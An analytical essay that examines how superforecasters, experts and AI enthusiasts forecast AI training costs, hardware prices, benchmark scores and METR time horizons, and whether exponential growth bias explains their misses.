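The hardware question was about the lowest retail price of a processor that can perform a billion operations a second. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was equivalent to 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. They expected prices to halve every 4.1 years after that, making computing about 80 times cheaper by 2050. One team cited a long-run trend of tenfold improvement per decade, which would make computing about 400 times cheaper over the same period.

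A falling price can't be extrapolated in a straight line for long, because subtracting the same amount each year soon takes it to zero. Timmers and Wagenaar also found that people extrapolate falling series much better than rising ones. So it isn't surprising that these forecasts use compound rates of decline. The teams' reasons for expecting a slower decline included a slowdown since 2010, physical limits on chips and the risk of a war over Taiwan. Those who expected faster progress mentioned optical and quantum computing.

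The superforecasters' starting level was much too low, though. Epoch AI's 2023 estimate of the best available hardware was about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, six times the superforecasters' median for the following year. One team found the reason when it reviewed its own work. Five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, and many forecasters had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article that the question mentioned. As a result, most of them had forecast future prices worse than those already available. The team thought this fully explained the disagreement about 2024.

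### Why the teams expected costs to rise slowly

Some forecasters expected low spending because they thought it had stopped growing. One team wrote that training costs had stayed around $10 million for several years, with Google's PaLM costing about as much as AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 chess and Go program. A forecaster who believes costs are flat sees no exponential trend to misjudge, and would consider $100 million by 2030 a bold forecast.

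Another team compared recent costs with a well-known trend that OpenAI had published in 2018, in which spending doubled every 3.6 months, or grew about tenfold a year. The team calculated that the largest training run of 2021 should have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion to keep up with the trend, but GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. By 2023 or 2024, the trend would have required $200 billion, more than the total budget of even the largest companies. By extrapolating the exponential correctly, the team saw that the trend had already failed.

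Other extrapolations had failed too. In 2020, Cotra thought it quite likely that some company would complete a $20 million training run by the end of that year and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. No published model cost close to either amount. Forecasters in 2022 therefore had good reason to distrust claims of very fast growth in spending.

But costs were still growing, only more slowly than OpenAI's trend implied. At 2.4x a year, GPT-3's $4.6 million in 2020 grows to $153 million in 2024, close to the estimates for Llama 3.1 and Gemini Ultra. Cottier and colleagues did not publish that rate until 2024. In 2022 the forecasters had only a handful of uncertain cost estimates, which made it easy to mistake slower growth for no growth.

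Limits on company budgets don't explain the forecasts well. They are a good reason to doubt a $200 billion training run, but hardly a reason to expect the largest run of 2030 to cost $100 million. Cotra's report points out that Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019. Growth of 2.4x a year from the superforecasters' own $35 million would reach $6.7 billion in 2030, which either company could have paid. A forecaster who mainly worried about budgets should have predicted fast growth in costs until about 2030, but the median forecast is far below that path from the start.

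Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has since grown from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In an August 2026 case study of the company, Epoch AI judged that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth in compute.

Several teams expected a shortage of training data to hold costs down. They cited research on DeepMind's Chinchilla, a language model that did well because DeepMind trained it on more text than usual for its size. One team reasoned that there would not be enough data for models with more than about 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so developers would build smaller, cheaper ones. But training compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text, so a smaller model is not cheaper to train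 if its developer uses correspondingly more text. A member of another team doubted that the shortage would last, because developers could train on video.

At least four teams thought that cheaper chips, better algorithms or the reuse of already trained models could offset the growing size of AI systems, and one expected costs to level off or even fall after 2030. This argument is coherent and fits a low forecast, but it assumes that developers would use efficiency gains to save money. In practice, they have mostly used them to train more capable models. Meta and Google also showed signs of cutting costs in 2022, and Cotra herself said that year that the fall in technology shares had made a billion-dollar training run by 2025 seem a little less likely.

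One team suggested that total spending on training might increase a good deal while each experiment stayed small, an idea that looks better now than it did in 2022. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of it went on the final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. As Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains, companies use many of these experiments to find a good training method before they commit to a long and expensive run. The team had instead proposed that developers would combine separate parts into one system, but it was right that the cost of the largest run could lag far behind total spending.

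### The forecasts inside two timeline models

Cotra's "biological anchors" model, published in 2020, shows how much these forecasts matter for AI dates. It starts with a wide range of estimates for R, the compute needed to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. She based them on comparisons with biology, such as the computation that a human brain performs over a lifetime, or that evolution performed in producing humans. The model then finds the year t in which

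S(t) × P(t) × A(t) ≥ R,

where S is spending on the largest run, P is operations per dollar and A is the gain in efficiency since 2020.

Hadshar kept Cotra's estimates of R and replaced her other inputs with the superforecasters' medians.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
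| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With Cotra's inputs, the model gives a 46 percent chance that a developer could afford the necessary compute by 2050. With the superforecasters' medians, it gives 20 percent. Hadshar estimates that the superforecasters' medians imply a median date of about 2090 for transformative AI, compared with Cotra's 2050. The most aggressive superforecaster inputs give about 2065, and the most conservative give a date after 2100. By 2022, Cotra had revised her own median to 2040.

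The doubling time of spending accounts for more of this difference than any other input. In Cotra's figures, spending grows about a thousandfold in 25 years unless it first reaches her ceiling of 1 percent of the largest economy's output, compared with about eightfold in the superforecasters' figures. The superforecasters' optimism about efficiency offsets little of this gap. Hadshar found that slowing their efficiency forecasts by a factor of 1.7 barely changed the results.

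Cotra's inputs are also an imperfect standard for judging the other forecasts. She projected a training cost of $1 billion by 2025, about twice the estimated cost of Grok 4, though the superforecasters underestimated by more than she overestimated.

In May 2023, Epoch AI released a similar model called the Direct Approach. It estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws, the measured relationships between an AI model's compute and its performance, instead of from biology. Its default inputs extend past trends and do not represent the overall views of Epoch's staff. In a second comparison, Hadshar put the XPT forecasts of spending and efficiency into the Direct Approach.

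| | Epoch's default inputs | Experts' inputs | Superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending per year | 34% to 91% | 5.7% to 19.5% | 6.4% to 11% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 49% | 38% |
| Chance by 2070 | 76% | 65% | 53% |

Spending was again the largest source of the difference, but efficiency contributed almost as much. Epoch had used newer data showing faster gains, so the superforecasters' range for efficiency was just below Epoch's.

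In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.75 percent. With their forecasts as inputs, Cotra's model gives about 35 percent and the Direct Approach gives 53 percent. Using the superforecasters' inputs instead of Epoch's lowers the Direct Approach's estimate by 23 percentage points, but their own estimate is another 49 points lower. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from something other than their forecasts of growth in spending and efficiency.

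Part of the gap between the superforecasters' forecasts and the two models' results comes from how transformative AI is defined. Both models treat its arrival as mainly a matter of having enough compute, whereas the survey asked about growth in world output of more than 15 percent in a year. A forecaster could expect very capable AI without expecting the economy to grow that fast. But the superforecasters also gave only a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070, well below both models' results. Hadshar thinks they probably would not have accepted Cotra's assumptions.

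These long-range answers were also rough. The superforecasters' median probability of growth above 15 percent was 3.75 percent by 2070 but only 3 percent by 2100. The probability of the same event can't be lower by a later date, so these medians can't support a precise argument about what the forecasters believed.

Forecasters may even have predicted low training costs because they expected AGI to arrive late, rather than the other way around. Someone who thinks AI will stay only moderately useful for decades has no reason to expect companies to spend billions on a training run. If she came to believe that AGI was near, she would probably raise her spending forecast too.

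### Kokotajlo's criticism

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who had reviewed Hadshar's first comparison, was baffled by the spending forecasts. He said the forecasters were so poorly informed that he pretended they had given more reasonable numbers. As he read the forecasts, even the most aggressive forecaster expected the most expensive training run to cost only $70 million by 2025 and $140 million by 2032. He asked whether they knew what GPT-4 had cost or had heard about Microsoft's investments in OpenAI.

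Kokotajlo later corrected the figures. He had relied on a doubling time that Hadshar calculated from the 2024 and 2050 forecasts, rather than on the forecasts for 2030, which had a median of $100 million and a 95th percentile of $250 million. He called his frustration a bit overblown but basically correct, since $250 million was still too low and the median was not far above what GPT-4 had already cost.

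His phrase "the most aggressive" is also inaccurate, because the $250 million is the median of the forecasters' 95th percentiles, and about half of them gave a higher figure. At least one forecaster gave astronomical sums for the distant future because they thought AI would cause explosive economic growth.

Someone replied to Kokotajlo that the forecasts were low but not ridiculous, because they dated from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI and much of what became known about GPT-4. Kokotajlo conceded the point about timing but answered that Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as computing. The corrected 95th percentile for 2030 is only half of that computing budget. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI could spread the money over several years and many training runs, but it shows that public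 information in 2022 suggested larger sums than most forecasters considered.

Kokotajlo also objected to putting XPT forecasts into Cotra's model at all. He argued that the compute requirement matters most, and the XPT had no question about it. Using the requirement he found reasonable and Cotra's other inputs, he got a median date of around 2030. The superforecasters' forecast of slow spending growth would push that date back too, but by less than it pushes back Cotra's.

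### Explanations other than exponential growth bias

Stale data can explain most of the error in the 2024 cost forecast. The superforecasters' median was 3.5 times the $10 million that one team took as the current cost. If they had known that GPT-4 would cost about $60 million and applied the same multiple, they would have forecast $210 million, close to the estimate for Gemini Ultra. Compounding makes little difference over two years. Starting from $10 million, growth of 2.4x a year gives $58 million, while repeating the first year's dollar increase in the second year gives $38 million.

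Stale data explains less of the 2030 forecast. The same correction would raise the median from $100 million to $600 million, only slightly more than Grok 4 cost in 2025. The superforecasters expected costs to grow by 19 percent a year after 2024. Better knowledge of GPT-4 would not necessarily have changed that rate, though it might have if it had convinced them that costs were not flat.

Anchoring on the present is a more likely cause of the low growth rate. People who anchor start from a familiar number and adjust it too little, and a forecast that is a modest multiple of current costs fits that pattern. Both anchoring and exponential growth bias produce forecasts that fall further behind as the horizon lengthens. However, someone who anchors may never estimate a growth rate, whereas exponential growth bias involves starting from a growing series and underestimating where it leads. Asking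 the forecasters to write down a yearly growth rate before naming a cost would have helped to distinguish the two.

Deference may have made the forecasts worse. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone and then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. A reader of the results suspected that superforecasters defer to one another because they know how good their colleagues' records are. The experts also revised their forecasts downward, away from what turned out to be the better answer. But they may have found the argument about flat costs persuasive, and the tournament rewarded people for writing persuasive arguments, so the revisions alone don't show whether the experts were deferring or had been persuaded.

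Many participants also knew little about AI. One team complained that the chip-price question had few forecasters, few arguments and erroneous inputs. Knowing the field better probably explains some of the difference between the experts' forecast of $60 million for 2024 and the superforecasters' $35 million. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the experts also expected spending to grow by less than 20 percent a year, and about two-thirds of them worked on AI or on existential risk in general.

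Exponential growth bias should affect every compounding quantity, but it could still be consistent with the contrast between the efficiency and cost forecasts, because the forecasters had much more help with efficiency. A published study gave them a starting point, a steady trend and a halving time of 16 months, and most members of one team extended that trend. For costs, they had scattered estimates and a published trend that no longer held. The Swiss students also judged growth better when they knew the doubling time. People with the same bias could therefore have compounded efficiency at the measured rate but, without a measured rate for costs, forecast them as a multiple of present costs.

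## How short-range forecasts of AI progress turned out

Forecasts of AI capabilities a few years ahead have more often been too low than too high, and superforecasters have missed by more than domain experts. But forecasters have also been too optimistic about other technologies, and some of those who expected the fastest AI progress predicted too much. Most of the misses concern benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI models. A benchmark score cannot grow exponentially for long, so a low forecast of one is weak evidence of how well the forecaster understands exponential growth.

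### The first results from the XPT

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that later occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
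| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes depended on language models getting better at reasoning, so a forecaster who underestimated that improvement would have gotten all four wrong. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about one in 32,000, but that would be the probability their forecasts implied for all four happening only if the outcomes were independent.

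The superforecasters had trouble with the AI questions but not with the tournament as a whole. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual superforecasters and experts did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, or one that predicted no change. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The results therefore seem to give only limited support to extrapolating exponential growth, where predicting no change would fail badly. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did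 not clearly beat the trend rule.

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in tonnes a year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

The superforecasters' predictions for direct air capture were 32 times too high, and the experts' were 60 times too high. People who generally underestimate growth should not make errors like these. The forecasts also do not look like those of skilled skeptics, who would have predicted little progress for the technologies that stalled. Most likely, the forecasters could not tell in advance which technologies would take off, so they predicted moderate progress for all of them.

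The experts forecast faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Some of their advantage on AI may therefore come from general optimism about the technologies they work on. The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so these results are little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust.

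### Steinhardt's contests

A year before the XPT, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose research group created the MATH benchmark, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reviews the first results.

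| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (classifying images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

On MATH and MMLU, the results fell in the far tails of the distributions forecasters had given. Forecasters did reasonably well on the other two benchmarks, though they overestimated progress on one of them.

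The forecasters underestimated progress on MATH, but the shape of their forecast suggests that they did not assume linear growth. The best score was 6.9 percent when the contest opened, and they expected 12.7 percent after the first year and more than 50 percent by 2025. This meant a gain of about 6 points in the first year and an average of more than 12 points a year after that, whereas a linear forecast would have had the same gain every year. Steinhardt had been surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high, but AI systems reached it three years early.

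The size of the miss also depended on a coincidence of timing. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3 percent on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) says that Minerva raised the record from 7 percent. If so, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high had the question resolved a day earlier.

The forecasters may not have been trying hard, and Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI, and the group used a tool without that limit. Minerva's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. Eli Lifland, who had published his own forecast, thought that even with better software he would very probably have put a score of 50 percent above his 95th percentile.

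A reader of Steinhardt's review suggested that forecasters should have looked at how scores on other benchmarks had changed. On LAMBADA, a test of language models, the best score rose from 7.3 percent to 49 percent within a year of the paper that introduced the test. A forecaster who knew this would have allowed for a sudden jump on MATH without extrapolating any exponential trend.

Knowing the field was not enough to prevent the mistake. Steinhardt thought the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse than the contestants, though he had no recorded forecasts to prove it. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI models could do.

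Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022 and did much better. He slightly overestimated progress on MATH, where the best score by June 2023 was 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and slightly underestimated progress on MMLU, where the result was at the 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well as he did.

He forecast MATH scores partly by listing ways models might improve and estimating how many points each would add. He thought a total gain of 14 points was easy to imagine, and the actual gain was 18 by his count. He had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data, but he had also expected some improvements that did not happen. This kind of forecast requires knowledge of how models work rather than a feel for compound growth.

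The Hypermind forecasters were badly wrong about MMLU for a second time, although they had a month longer than Steinhardt and could read his public criticism of their forecast. He had pointed out that their median of 72.5 percent was below the score of about 74.2 percent that combining two existing systems would already give. A participant in both this contest and the XPT guessed that Hypermind's display of current scores encouraged poorly informed forecasters to stay too close to them, which would be anchoring.

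The XPT superforecasters also used out-of-date information. In the tournament's first stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55 percent, barely above what Minerva had just achieved. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament. The AI experts' early forecasts were much higher, but Steinhardt notes that they may have heard about Minerva in time. He ranked the experts above the superforecasters, but he did so in 2023, when he could compare both groups' forecasts for 2024 only with newer forecasts from Metaculus.

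### The AI Impacts milestones

In its surveys, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach milestones such as folding laundry or writing a history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their forecasts for 32 milestones with what had happened by 2023.

The researchers surveyed in 2016 did well. Their median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for another six. They expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that it did. Their worst miss was on the video game *Angry Birds*. They were 90 percent sure that AI would beat the best human players by 2023, but it had not.

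When Alexander graded the 2022 survey's forecasts in 2023, a milestone could be early or still open but not late, because every median date was 2024 or later. This limits what can be concluded from the result that AI had reached nine of the milestones early, which makes the researchers surveyed in 2022 seem to have done much worse on the same milestones.

Eight of the nine milestones that AI reached came when the researchers had given them less than a 10 percent chance of having happened by then. If the forecasts were well calibrated, we would expect only about three of the 32 milestones to come that early.

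Some of those eight were failures to notice what AI had already done. AI had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but in 2022 the researchers' median forecast for this milestone was 2027. Other milestones are a fairer test. ChatGPT reached five of them three months after the survey ended, but the researchers had expected these to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a problem of a given difficulty, regardless of the current year. Someone who always says "about six years" for a moderately hard task would have said 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If AI manages the task in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five. The surveys partly fit this account. Over the six years between them, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later, half the shift expected if people always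 gave the same number of years.

Like exponential growth bias, this habit makes forecasts too late when progress accelerates. But a researcher with the habit never estimates how fast anything is growing, so teaching her to calculate compound growth would not help. The researchers also misjudged the order of the milestones, not just the speed of progress. The order they expected had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the order in which AI reached them.

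AI may also be harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis that compared Metaculus forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before. The forecasts beat the formula by 0.88 points on the AI questions and by 1.25 points on questions of all kinds. The AI questions may have been harder, or Metaculus users may have known less about AI.

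### The AI 2025 survey

People who expect rapid AI progress have also made forecasts that can be checked against results. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Partway through, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best scores on several of the survey's benchmarks.

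The respondents came mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73 percent said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. If exponential growth bias makes people sceptical of fast AI progress, these respondents should have had less of this bias than most people.

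| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

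The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents had argued that SWE-bench scores would rise quickly because companies tune their models for it, and because benchmark scores tend to approach the maximum quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. On Cybench, some said only that the problems seemed hard, without extrapolating the existing trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in case these made their models look dangerous.

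Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but their forecasts were no more accurate. Respondents who expected such machines later were slightly more accurate, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's members did well overall, with Jonas Vollmer coming 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Each did worst on a question where he had overestimated progress, Vollmer on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

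The survey's forecasts on subjects other than benchmarks were also too high in some cases and too low in others. Respondents expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it.

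### Forecasts made since late 2025

LEAP asked its panel in November and December 2025 about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

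A reader pointed out that these percentages were based on only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, so the forecast of 14 percent amounted to about two problems. GPT-5.2 still reached the 2030 forecast about five years early, but a few lucky solutions can change the score a lot.

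Not every panelist shared the error in the low group median. A quarter of the superforecasters expected much faster progress, predicting at least 60 percent by the end of 2030.

METR's time horizon is a better measure for this purpose because it has no upper limit. In LEAP's eighth wave, median forecasts of the longest horizon at 80 percent success by the end of 2026 ranged from 3 hours among the public to 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

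The public's median forecast for December was therefore already too low in May. The experts' and superforecasters' medians will also be too low if the record rises by more than about 10 to 13 percent in the rest of the year. However, the record jumps whenever METR measures a better model, as the MATH record did with Minerva. On 7 May, the horizon still had to double to reach each of the three forecasts.

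Forecasters who work on AI full time have also had trouble predicting this measure. In mid-January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest reported time horizon at 50 percent success would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, this already seemed clearly too conservative to her, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. In the following months she decided that AI had proved this wrong, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

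Julian Schrittwieser, whose essay accused others of misjudging exponentials, predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026, and that at least one would match human experts across many industries by the end of the year. Whether the first forecast came true depends on how reliable the work has to be. METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more for a 50 percent success rate, at least twice what he predicted, but at less than half a working day for an 80 percent success rate. The second forecast depends on which industries count and who judges the match, so people will probably still disagree about it after the year ends.

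### Why a missed benchmark is weak evidence of bias

A benchmark score is the share of problems that a model solves, so it can't exceed 100 percent. If models improve steadily, the score tends to follow an S-curve, because most problems are too hard at first and only the hardest remain at the end. For example, if the odds of solving a typical problem triple every year, a score of 10 percent (odds of 1 to 9) rises to 25 percent (odds of 3 to 9) a year later.

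The table compares this model's scores with two forecasts made after the first year. For each later year, one forecast adds 15 points, the same gain as in the first year, and the other multiplies the score by 2.5.

| Year | Actual score | Adding 15 points a year | Multiplying by 2.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 75% | 55% | 156% |
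| 4 | 90% | 70% | 391% |

The linear forecast is too low, as it would be if growth were exponential, but the exponential forecast is worse and soon exceeds 100 percent, which is impossible. A linear forecast that starts later can be too high. For example, someone who sees the score rise from 50 to 75 percent and adds another 25 points will predict 100 percent.

Some forecasters overlook a benchmark's maximum score. Epoch AI calculated that the highest possible average score on RE-Bench is about 1.82, yet some respondents in the AI 2025 survey predicted more than that. Such limits can matter soon after a benchmark appears, because leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

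Events such as an Olympiad gold medal are even less suited to testing for the bias, because a system either wins gold or does not, and a series of years without a medal does not show a growth rate. A superforecaster who gave gold a 2 percent chance by 2025 may have done so for reasons other than misjudging compounding. She may not have known how close the best systems were, may have thought that written proofs needed a new method, or may have guessed.

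Forecasters were often too confident about benchmarks. Results should fall outside a well-calibrated forecaster's 90 percent intervals about one time in ten, and the misses on MATH and MMLU were too frequent and too large for that. But people can be overconfident about anything, including football results, so this overconfidence isn't specific evidence that they misjudge growth.

### The closest thing to a clean test

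The AI 2025 survey's question about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI comes closest to a clean test of the bias. Annualized revenue is the current rate of sales scaled up to a full year. Revenue compounds and is not near a ceiling, and the outcome is known. The survey also has explanations from 33 respondents, which show some of the reasoning behind their forecasts.

The survey gave the starting revenue as $4.7 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling $4.7 billion gives $14.1 billion, close to the median forecast, so they seem to have multiplied correctly by the growth rate they expected.

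Two other mistakes account for the shortfall. The starting figure was too low because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by the end of that year the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew 4.8-fold in a year, faster than the respondents expected. If they had applied the growth they expected to the correct starting figure, they would have forecast about $21.8 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the old figure explains almost half of the miss and the faster growth explains the rest.

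This counts against exponential growth bias as the cause of that miss, but the question covered too short a period for the bias to have much effect. Someone who expects revenue to triple in a year needs only one multiplication to forecast it, and Levy and Tasoff's participants mostly answered correctly when growth ran for only one period. The respondents were also AI enthusiasts, not the generalists whose late AGI dates are in dispute.

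Kokotajlo and his colleagues came much closer on revenue in AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Their figure for OpenAI's annualized revenue was $18 billion, and the actual figure was around $20 billion, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. But OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario, and AI sped up AI research less than the scenario predicted. The project attributes most of the gap in research speed-up to having since revised its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025.

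Longer-range forecasts of compounding quantities would reveal more. The spending forecasts in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* run to 2050, but old information about costs makes them hard to interpret.

The respondents to LEAP's time-horizon question included superforecasters, and the question's wording creates no ceiling problem. However, the panel's answers are consistent with two kinds of reasoning. In METR's original trend, which began in 2019, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and it has grown faster since 2024.

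| Reasoning, starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 | Forecast for end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubles every four months, compounded correctly | 6.4 hours |
| Doubles every seven months, compounded correctly | 3.4 hours |
| Doubled in the last four months, then adds the same amount every four months | 3.1 hours |
| Superforecasters' median | 3.5 hours |
| Experts' median | 3.4 hours |
| Public's median | 3 hours |

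A panelist who expected a return to the older trend and compounded correctly would have forecast almost the same horizon as one who recognized the faster trend but extrapolated it linearly. Todd faced the same choice of trends in early 2025 and hedged between them. The outcome in December will show how far off the medians were, but judging whether panelists compounded correctly requires knowing the doubling times they had in mind.

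## Whether the AI trends will last

Forecasters have good reason to expect AI progress to slow only if something is likely to slow it. Until spring 2026, when the newest models became too capable for the best-known measure, measured progress showed no sign of slowing. The better arguments for a slowdown concern money, chips and training methods. They suggest slower growth at some point between 2027 and the early 2030s, not a plateau.

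### Current growth rates

In January 2026, METR (2026) updated its estimates of how fast the time horizon is growing. The table lists them with the latest estimates for compute, spending and efficiency. The training compute figure is from Epoch AI in 2024, but *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) still used it as the best available.

| Trend | Growth per year | Doubling time |
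|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models (Epoch AI) | 4x to 5x | 5 to 6 months |
| Cost of the most expensive training runs (Cottier and colleagues) | 2.4x | 9.5 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency (Whitfill and colleagues) | 3.5x | 6.6 months |
| Time horizon at 50 percent success, since 2019 (METR) | 3.6x | 197 days |
| The same, since 2023 (METR) | 6.9x | 131 days |
| The same, since 2024 (METR) | 17x | 89 days |

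Companies' total spending has recently grown faster than the cost of individual training runs. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic imply growth of a little over 4x a year since 2023, though the figures cover all compute and infrastructure, not just training.

The efficiency figure is by far the least certain. Whitfill and colleagues took the growth in time horizon, worked out how much effective compute it required, and subtracted the growth in training compute. Their 95 percent interval runs from 1.9x to 37x a year. Combined with 4.5x growth in training compute, their central estimate means effective compute grows about 16x a year, close to the fifteenfold growth in the earlier examples. The ends of the interval give 9x and 167x, so a millionfold rise would take more than six years at the low end and less than three at the high end.

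The time horizon has the best-documented trend. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Later models strengthened the evidence for an acceleration, but some of the measured acceleration comes from a change of tasks. In its January update, METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, making the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days with the new set, compared with 109 days with the old one.

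| Model | Date | Time horizon at 50 percent success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (date of METR's result) | at least 16 hours |

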